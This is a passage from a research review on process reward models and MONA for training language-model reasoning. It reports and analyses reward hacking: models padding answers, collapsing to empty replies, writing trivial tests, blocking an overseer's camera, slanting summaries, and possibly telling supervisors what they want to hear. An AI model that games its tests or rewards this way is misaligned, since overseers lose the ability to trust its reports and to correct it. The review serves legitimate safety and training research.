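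ProcessBench directly tests error-finding on 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that most PRMs in the first tests did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models prompted to critique each step, and worse than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Human labels still seem to help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels", and the best overall result came from a Qwen PRM trained with large-scale step supervision.

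Language models used as judges can also choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one, and found that they often chose correctly after an invalid critique. It then tested three automatic ways to grade critiques. One asked another language model whether a critique was correct. The other two measured how closely the critique matched a human critique of the same answers, either on every point or only on the main arguments. Asking a language model was less accurate than matching, by 12% to 59%. The test had only 49 examples, but it suggests that an automatic judge does much better when it has a human critique to compare against.

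### Does training on step judgements help?

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K using GRPO. A program compared the model's calculations with those in the reference solution. The step reward was the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference.

In the baker problem, the reference results are 96, 72, 36 and 21. The faulty solution has 96, 72, 34 and 19, so it gets a step reward of 0.5 and an outcome reward of 0. Another solution might first calculate that three quarters of 12 trays is 9 trays, then continue with 72, 36 and 21. This solution is correct, but its step reward is only 0.75 because 9 doesn't appear in the reference.

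| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

With 1,319 test problems, the ten-point gap between the pure rewards has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers ran each setting only once, and a second run might have come out differently. The dip at 10% could be a real conflict between the two rewards, as they suggest, or variation between runs.

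The step reward also uses a worked solution to every training problem, while the outcome reward uses only the final number. The experiment doesn't include a model trained only to imitate those solutions, so it can't separate the benefit of scoring steps from the benefit of having the solutions.

The process-only model's reasoning was not sounder, although the paper's abstract says it was. On a sample of 45 questions, the model scored 0.22 for logical validity, compared with 0.40 for the outcome-only model and 0.60 for the model with 90% of the weight on steps. Its solutions were also the most long-winded. Uesato and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their annotators read the steps, whereas this program only compared numbers and so could accept a step that contained the right number but made no sense.

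Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) could not get step rewards to work in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. One of their two tasks is to work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes, or answer "Unknown" if a link is missing. The other is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. On the price task, GRPO with only outcome rewards taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for half of the questions.

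The researchers tried many designs:

- They split the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, at line breaks or at explicit tags.
- They took step scores from a language model, from a program that checked intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty.
- They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or combined the two rewards.

None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either task. Any reward that looked plausible suited only one of the tasks. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how thorough each one was.

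Correct worked solutions were far more useful as examples to imitate than as a source of step scores. Adding one to every group of rollouts, as if the model had written it, raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the price task from 50.0% to 99.3%, though a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only 60.6%.

Both groups checked intermediate values with a program but got opposite results. This may be due to how capable the models were before training. Palandye and colleagues' model already answered a third of its problems correctly, so it probably wrote many correct steps for the reward to reinforce. Liu and colleagues' models solved less than 1% of the answerable price questions, and they could easily be right half the time by answering "Unknown".

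Computing time matters too. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on equal computing budgets. Step rewards from sampled continuations led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates but trailed it by 7.8 points after the same training time. A PRM avoids the extra sampling because it can score a whole solution in one pass. But when the study replaced the continuations with a learned scorer that needed little compute, the method still finished about a point behind outcome-only GRPO at equal training time.

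### What counts as a good step?

A step can be correct without being useful. In the first phase of collecting PRM800K, labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. Lightman and colleagues dropped the procedure after collecting about 5% of the labels.

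*Let's Verify Step by Step* also describes "neutral" in two ways. The body of the paper uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading, while the labelling instructions use it for a correct, easily checked step that doesn't move the solution forward. The difference hardly mattered for choosing among solutions, since counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.4%. It would matter more in training, where rewarding every correct step can encourage a model to add steps that achieve nothing.

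Steps are harder to judge for search agents, which answer a question by writing search queries, reading the documents that come back, and searching again if necessary. An agent can recover from a bad query if the next one finds the right page, so a judge can't dismiss every step after the first mistake the way labellers do in mathematics. A step can also be logical but rest on a claim that none of the documents supports.

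Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, had a language model, QwQ-32B, label about 110,000 steps of this kind as good or bad. To check the labels, a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 500 steps by the same written rules. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

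A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Type of step | Steps compared | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

For reasoning steps, chance agreement is about 50%, so κ is (0.56 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.12. With only 50 steps, the true value could plausibly be between slightly below zero and about 0.4, but even 0.4 is far below the figure for answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of deciding whether a passage of reasoning added useful new information. The disagreement did little damage to their training data because separate reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of it. Such labels would be close to useless for a model that works through a problem mostly by reasoning.

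The high agreement on answers is less impressive than it looks, because the labelling instructions included the correct answer. To a large extent the judges were checking an outcome. The other studies also gave their judges some form of the answer:

| Study | When a step counts as good | What the judge has |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No major mistake so far | Reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues | Correct and reasonable | Correct final answer |
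| Palandye and colleagues | Matches a reference calculation | Reference solution |
| Kim and colleagues | Makes a verifiable contribution | Correct final answer |

Direct judgements therefore depend more on the answer key than they seem to. A labeller who knows that the baker's profit is supposed to be $19 may check $34 less critically.

Even so, step-level training has had some success with search agents. Kim and colleagues compared ReasonRAG, a 2025 system trained with step-level rewards, with Search-R1, which learned from final answers alone. Across five sets of questions, ReasonRAG gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time on average, against 32.0% for Search-R1. It was almost five points better on two sets that require combining several facts and somewhat worse on the other three. However, according to Kim and colleagues, ReasonRAG scores each step by the quality of the final answer,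 so it is better evidence for credit computed from outcomes than for direct judgement.

PRO-Step judges the steps themselves. It explores several alternatives at each point, pairs better steps with worse ones, and trains the agent to prefer the better. It averaged 34.5%, 2.5 points more than Search-R1, after training on 5,000 questions compared with Search-R1's roughly 170,000. Without the step judge, the same procedure averaged 32.7%, so the judge accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points. But the gain depends on how much weight the judge gets. Somewhat more weight lowered the average to 31.4%, below the result without the judge, and a further increase raised it to 33.4%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance may account for part of these differences.

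A judge also has to suit the task. Kim and colleagues used two existing PRMs, one trained on mathematics and the other on several subjects, to choose among up to 128 of a search agent's solutions. The chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew, and were often worse than those picked by a simple majority vote. Both PRMs could recognize coherent reasoning, but neither checked it against the documents, so a larger pool gave them more chances to pick a convincing solution with invented facts.

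## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores?

A PRM that picks the best of 128 answers can only select from what the model already writes. But in reinforcement learning, any kind of text the PRM overrates can become more common until the model writes little else.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by making a PRM's score the only reward. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. They also recorded how many answers were correct, but did not use this in training. They tried two public PRMs, which define step scores differently.

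| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| What a step score estimates | Chance of eventual success | Whether the step is correct |
| Score for the whole solution | The last step's score | The lowest step score |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy during training | Peaked at 3% to 4% | Fell to 0% |

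A peak of 3% to 4% is about one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the model ended up writing "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" every time. This sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM trained to find mistakes gives it the maximum score.

Before these runs, Tiwari and colleagues had edited existing solutions to see how this changed their scores from two seven-billion-parameter PRMs. When they changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average and the Skywork PRM's by 0.45. When they removed the question, the scores fell by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. The Qwen PRM thus reacted strongly when the solution contradicted the question but hardly at all when the question was missing, which fits the collapse to an empty sentence. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of swapping in an unrelated question. The main text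 describes the Skywork PRM as better at catching the swap, but the summary table shows a larger average drop for the Qwen PRM (0.32 against 0.20).

### How much of the gain was style?

With the Skywork PRM, the model kept writing elaborate solutions, so it is less obvious what the PRM was rewarding. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. If the PRM's scores depended only on the reasoning, the reworded solutions would get the same scores.

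| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |
| From the trained model, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the average score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, so the paper attributes 43% of the gain to style. It calls the remaining 0.226 (57%) the content component. That part of the gain wasn't necessarily better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero even though the new content scored higher.

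Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. The much bigger drop after training suggests the model found particular wording that the PRM overrates, although the two figures come from PRMs of different sizes. A direct search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions also worked very well against the small Skywork PRM, but had little or no success against the two larger PRMs.

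The training runs involved only one small policy and two families of PRM, and the problems were so hard for the policy that there was very little correct reasoning for any reward to reinforce. Outcome rewards would probably have failed too, since almost every group of rollouts would have contained only wrong answers. The experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise almost to its maximum while accuracy doesn't improve, but not how often this happens on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

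### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. When the rewards are step scores, a longer answer therefore earns more in total. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where the third score is low because the step contains a serious mistake. The model then adds five empty steps, such as "Let us continue carefully", and the PRM gives each of them 0.9 because they contain no error. The table compares four ways of combining the scores, with a correct three-step solution for reference.

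| Rule | Wrong, three steps | Wrong, with five empty steps | Correct, three steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded wrong solution more than twice the score of the correct one. Averaging them still rewards padding, though less, while taking their product or minimum does not.

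*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the minimum step score instead of the sum. Its method, PURE, credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps 0. In the example, the first three steps get 0.2 and the five empty ones get 0. Under the sum, the first empty step would get 4.5, its own score plus those of the four after it.

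In a blog post about the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they didn't choose the product because it shrinks towards zero as solutions get longer and makes no sense with negative scores, which their PRM gives to bad steps. They also point out that researchers already used the minimum or the product when using a PRM to choose among finished answers, and used the sum only in training.

To avoid rewriting the training software, PURE replaces each score rᵢ with a weighted version and then adds them up as usual:

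rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lowest score gets nearly all the weight when T is small. With T = 0.1, as in PURE, the three-step wrong solution is worth 0.201 and the padded one 0.204, so padding adds almost nothing.

A model can also exploit a sum of step scores without padding. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step answer from their own training, in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores and some of the calculations negative scores. Under the sum, the update made planning more likely and calculating less likely, and models trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Using the minimum instead lowered the probability of every step, and lowered the first wrong step's the most.

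Adding up step scores can also reward repetition. In the one-problem AIME experiment with partial credit for milestones, Clay and colleagues guarded against models that repeat early steps to collect the same credit again. The language model that awarded the credit also flagged circular reasoning, which reduced the reward by 0.3. But a correct final answer always earned the full reward of 1, and one known near miss earned 0.6, whatever the steps looked like. These rules work for a problem that the researchers have studied closely, but every other problem would need new ones.

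### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They compared three kinds of reward: the PRM alone, checked final answers alone, and a combination that used the PRM on every problem and checked final answers on a random tenth of them. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

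| Model | Before training | PRM only | Checked answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with a process reward model (PRM) alone worked about as well as training with an answer key for all 8,000 problems. The runs that used the PRM also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

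The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the PRM-only version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. With both rewards, the same model averages 53.3, but almost all of its gain over training with checked answers alone comes from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

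The table also uses the best saved version of each model. This matters most for the PRM-only runs, because their later versions were much worse.

### The minimum doesn't prevent empty answers

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average score had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates, but at update 270 the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The models had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all.

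They attribute this to the PRM scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." is a harmless way to begin an answer and a failure only if the answer stops there.

Using the lowest step score as the reward can't correct this, and it may even favour very short answers. If each step has a 95% chance of avoiding a low score, a ten-step solution avoids one about 60% of the time, and a one-step answer 95% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen PRM run also used the lowest step score and collapsed within 100 updates. It may have collapsed sooner than PURE because the policy could solve almost none of its problems. Most real attempts would have contained at least one bad step, which gave the empty sentence a larger advantage.

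Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in *PRPO*. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, its answers got shorter until they were meaningless strings. They suggest that this happens because negative credit early in an answer makes the model less likely to reach later good steps. For example, 100 early tokens with a credit of −0.05 each outweigh one later token with a credit of +1. The easiest way to avoid the early penalties is to end the answer. They describe their mathematical argument for this as incomplete.

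*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a PRM trained on step labels with one trained without them. With the labelled PRM, the policy eventually wrote empty or nonsensical answers. With the unlabelled PRM, reward hacking began much later, and the policy then wrote a single step and stopped. In another run, the policy wrote its full solution as one long step, so the PRM had no separate steps to score.

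Cheng and colleagues had caused a similar one-step failure through their choice of baseline. They first subtracted from each step's credit the average score per step in the other answers to the same question. Each extra step meant subtracting this baseline again, so between two answers with the same minimum step score, the one with fewer steps did better. The model learned to write a single, very long step. Averaging over tokens instead of steps removed the problem.

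Checking a tenth of the final answers kept PURE stable for the full 500 updates, even though the PRM still supplied most of the reward. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at update 365. The cause this time was long, highly repetitive answers that the answer checker had accepted as correct. They first appeared at update 361, and within a few more updates the model learned to repeat itself everywhere. Giving these answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

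### Adjusting step scores by the final answer

If a few checked answers can delay hacking, checking every answer and letting the result limit the step scores might prevent it. PRPO, the method of Ding and colleagues, divides an answer into segments and gives each token in a segment this advantage:

(PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome − group average)

The figures 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Apart from a penalty for long answers, the outcome is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the group average is −0.5, so the shift is +1.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones.

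| Segment's PRM score | Advantage in a correct answer | Advantage in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.88 | +0.88 |
| 0.2 | +0.46 | −1.54 |

This is close to the right way to assign credit in the baker problem. The two sound steps before the $34 would get positive credit despite the wrong profit, and the faulty step would get negative credit. But the formula gives the same credit to a segment that only looks sound. An empty answer with a PRM score of 1.0 would get +1.23 in this group. Correct answers would get more, which may be why this problem didn't appear in the reported runs.

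PRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO, a difference of 16 problems out of 500. PURE reached 64.2%, and adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%. With the 7B version, PRPO scored 72.0%, PURE 71.4% and GRPO 69.8%. These results are some evidence that step scores help, but almost no evidence that PRPO uses them better than PURE.

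*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) limits the PRM more strictly. Its method, PROGRS, combines the step scores into one score per answer. If an answer is wrong, PROGRS subtracts the average score of all the wrong answers in the group. Correct answers keep their full score. PROGRS then adds the result to the usual outcome advantage.

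In one of the paper's examples, the task is to maximize a fraction containing four positive numbers. The model sets all four equal and gets ¾, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning is orderly, so the PRM gives the solution a score of 0.736. The other wrong answers are fluent too, and the average score for all of them is 0.643. Subtracting that average leaves the solution with a bonus of only 0.093.

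The paper describes this subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That is true of a constant subtracted from every answer, but not of one subtracted only from the wrong ones. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the average of ∇ log π over all answers, counting correct ones as zero, is

∇(1 − p) = −∇p

Subtracting μ from every wrong answer's score therefore adds μ∇p, times the weight of the process bonus, to the average update. This pushes the model towards correct answers, which is probably why the method works. The paper's comparison supports this explanation. With groups of four rollouts, subtracting one average from all answers gave 63.8% on MATH-500, and subtracting it only from wrong answers gave 74.1%.

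With groups of eight, PROGRS raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards and 69.7% for outcome rewards with twice as many rollouts. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%, so using an unadjusted PRM was slightly worse than using none. Results for a seven-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% versus 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% versus 66.0%).

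PROGRS gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it uses process information without solving credit assignment within the answer. Its main use is to rank wrong answers, which lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout fails. In those groups, the PRM's scores alone determine the training signal, so reward hacking would be easiest there.

Padding, for instance, can still raise a wrong answer's reward relative to other wrong answers. PROGRS averages the scores within windows of three steps, lowers the average for windows where the scores vary a lot, and then averages the windows. The solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.42. Adding the five empty steps creates two windows with little variation and raises the result to 0.74.

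### Step scores that multiply to the chance of success

Zheng Zhang's team took a different approach and changed how the PRM learns. In conditional reward modelling, the method of Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, the scorer predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes irreparably wrong at step t, given that it was still sound before. The chance that the whole solution is correct is then

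S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If h is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for three steps, S is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16. The rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −1.61, which add up to log S.

This sum is the logarithm of the product that PURE's developers rejected. Here the product need not shrink as solutions get longer, because the scorer trains on whole solutions. Training pushes S up for correct solutions, so the scorer learns to keep h near zero at every step. It pushes S down for wrong solutions and also teaches the scorer to place the failure at the first wrong step. No reward is above zero, so extra steps can't raise the total.

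The scorer chose better among candidate solutions when it was trained with the first-error labels. Without them, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128, whereas with all of them it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. Training with labels for a tenth of the wrong solutions recovered about half of the difference at 128 candidates.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward, then tested the resulting models on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

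| Reward | Without checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward modelling | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Checked answers only | – | 43.7 |

In reinforcement learning, conditional reward modelling without an answer key did better than checked answers alone. With ordinary process reward models, the reward climbed quickly while the model wrote longer, more repetitive answers and its accuracy fell. This didn't happen with conditional reward modelling. The size of the gain is less certain than the averages suggest. On the 2024 AIME, adding checked answers to conditional reward modelling lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30 that may well be chance.

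The paper justifies its reward with Ng and colleagues' theorem on safe bonuses, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here because the final potential, log S, varies from answer to answer. Without checked answers, the policy maximizes a learned estimate that its answer is correct. An empty answer would get the highest possible total, zero, unless the scorer scored it as a failure. Like PURE's scorer, this one also takes only the text so far as input. The good results therefore show that this scorer was harder to exploit in these runs, but the mathematics doesn't rule out exploitation in longer ones.

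### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning models and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

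DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for choosing among answers and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. It also said its failures didn't prove that PRMs could never work. DeepSeek's report gives no figures for these attempts, so readers can't compare them directly with the later methods.

The repairs have not made steps easier to define. PRPO starts a new segment where the model is least certain about the next token, because those points often fall between two thoughts. When Ding and colleagues cut the same answers at random, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 64.4% to 2.4%, and equal-length segments gave 29.8%. A method this sensitive to segment boundaries will be hard to use when nobody knows where the steps should begin. The answers in the PROGRS experiments had about 12 to 18 steps and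 averaged roughly 700 to 1,200 tokens. DeepSeek allowed up to 65,536 tokens, which gave the model room to backtrack and try other approaches.

Research has made more progress on labels. PROGRS can tolerate a PRM that overrates all fluent answers equally, because it uses only the differences in score between wrong answers. Conditional reward modelling needs few first-error labels, and it learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels. But all these methods need a scorer that ranks steps or answers correctly, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method in biology, business, health, history and physics, where it usually did better than the alternatives, but only at choosing among finished answers.

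PURE and DeepSeek both conclude that reward hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only reward. PURE's runs with some checked answers stayed stable for 500 updates, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Updating the PRM during training, as PRIME does, may help it keep up with the policy, but requires training a second model throughout. Training can also be sensitive to how the PRM's scores are normalized. When Ding and colleagues normalized them by the current batch in PRPO instead of using fixed figures, accuracy rose to 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data.

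The repairs also don't resolve DeepSeek's complaint about computation. In the PRPO experiments, scoring the steps lengthened each update from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, and the PRM ran on eight GPUs, as many as the training itself used. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare methods by the number of rollouts and acknowledge that this leaves out most of the PRM's computation. Neither paper includes a comparison with an outcome-only run given the same computing time, which could train for longer or sample more answers.

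## Does scoring a model's written reasoning make it safer?

DeepSeek dropped process reward models because models learned to exploit them. Some safety researchers still favour judging steps because they worry that, when agents act in the world, rewarding results can reinforce harmful ways of getting them. The research organization Ought made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought contrasts systems trained end to end on final results with systems whose tasks people have split into understandable parts so that they can supervise the reasoning directly.

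Ought argues that training on a model's steps is useful for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, because people can judge the steps even though the results can rarely be checked in time to train on. Ought also argues that training only on steps is safer, because a model can't game a measure of results if training doesn't use one.

### Why judging steps might be safer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending phishing emails. If the reward is profit, training makes phishing more likely, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Under process-based supervision, a person judges each proposed email before the agent sends it, and profit does not affect the score. Training can then reinforce phishing only if the person approves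 of it.

This protection works only if the supervisor judges each step before seeing its consequences, and each score reinforces or discourages only what the model did since its previous step. If the score for step 9 also gave credit to step 2, the model could learn to use step 2 to set up an easy success later.

Neither condition limits how the model thinks between steps. It could reason for hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose one email. Each step is therefore the outcome of an unsupervised process, and training favours whatever thinking leads to approved steps. That can include working out what the supervisor wants to hear, much as policies trained against a process reward model learn to write fluent but wrong steps. Supporters of the approach accept this risk because a model that oversells its proposals seems much less dangerous than one that has learned to steal passwords.

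The argument also covers only harmful behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce. A model might acquire its own aims, propose good steps while doing so served those aims, and act differently when it got the chance. Approval of its earlier steps would be little evidence against this possibility.

### Can a model outperform its supervisor?

The main objection is that a model trained this way may not be good enough to compete with one trained on results. Suppose an agent has spent three weeks moving a company's records to a new database and proposes renaming one column. The supervisor can see that this is harmless. But to know that it will get the project moving again, she would need much of what the agent has learned in those three weeks, so judging the step properly could take almost as long as doing the work.

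Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. A good agent looks up information it lacks, but the supervisor can't see which information that is. She can only reward requests that sound sensible, so the agent may learn to request information it already has.

The usual reply is that people can recognize a good step they could not have produced. Someone who can't write a novel can often tell which of two plots is better. A model that imitates its supervisor learns only what she would do, but one trained on her approval can search many options and propose one she would never have thought of.

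Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the supervisor scores each step by how well she would do from there, and the model always picks the step with the highest immediate reward plus score, the model does at least as well as the supervisor. In the two-room problem from Jia and colleagues, a supervisor who always takes the worse option gets 0. A model trained on her scores gets ⅔. It could have got 1, but she can't tell what a room is worth to a more capable agent. The theorem also assumes that she estimates her own prospects correctly, which real supervisors often won't do.

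### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) turns these ideas into a training method. "Myopic" means that training looks only one step ahead. Foresight has to come from the overseer, who may be a person or a model and who estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. If rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i of T, the two methods credit the step as follows:

ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

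MONA: rᵢ + the overseer's approval of step i

Step scores alone don't provide the protection. If training also credits each step with later scores, as usual, it still rewards the model for using one step to make the next ones easier to score well on. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same step rewards in their main experiments and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

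In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's reward depended mainly on the share of tests it passed, and the test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. In a hypothetical case where the model's code would pass seven of ten thorough tests but all ten trivial ones, writing the trivial tests would earn a higher code score.

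| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score for the code | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests over non-trivial ones, while MONA favours neither. The method's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to notice that the tests are trivial.

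The models behaved as this arithmetic predicts. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model simply called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The setting was somewhat artificial because the model was already good at such problems, and the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

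In a second experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. Each box earned 1 point, and a camera ended the game when it detected the first one going in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's released data and new results with a trained model as the overseer.

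| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal overseer computed its approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Real tasks don't have such an overseer, so the last row is closer to practice. The zero in that row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task might still cheat if it were more capable. The low success rate is equally weak evidence against trained overseers, because Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the result to too little training.

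MONA can also remove a behavior that an agent has already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to deliver one box instead. This suggests that the method changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering camera-blocking.

### What MONA costs

MONA works only if the overseer's approval is a prediction. If the overseer waits for the results before scoring, they affect the score, and the model again has an incentive to manipulate them. This rules out step labels computed from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in a task where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides on it. They based the approval of each summary on the decision a frozen model made from it. The model in training learned to slant its summaries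 so that the frozen model made the decisions that earned the reward, although the summaries were supposed to leave out the information those decisions depended on.

The predictions also limit what the model can learn. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA is therefore a poor choice for Go, where the rules define winning exactly. It is better suited to tasks where nobody fully trusts the measure of success.

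The model can still do something bad within a single step. In the programming task, it could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. The fix is to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but if they are very small, the model depends on her for nearly all its planning. Training over a few steps at a time is a compromise. In the box experiment, training over more steps at a time made up for a poor overseer but also made camera-blocking more common.

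Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking, and that MONA will become worthwhile when models can use strategies that people can't recognize as harmful. Others trust this detection less, partly because it often relies on reading the model's written reasoning.

### Penalties on written reasoning

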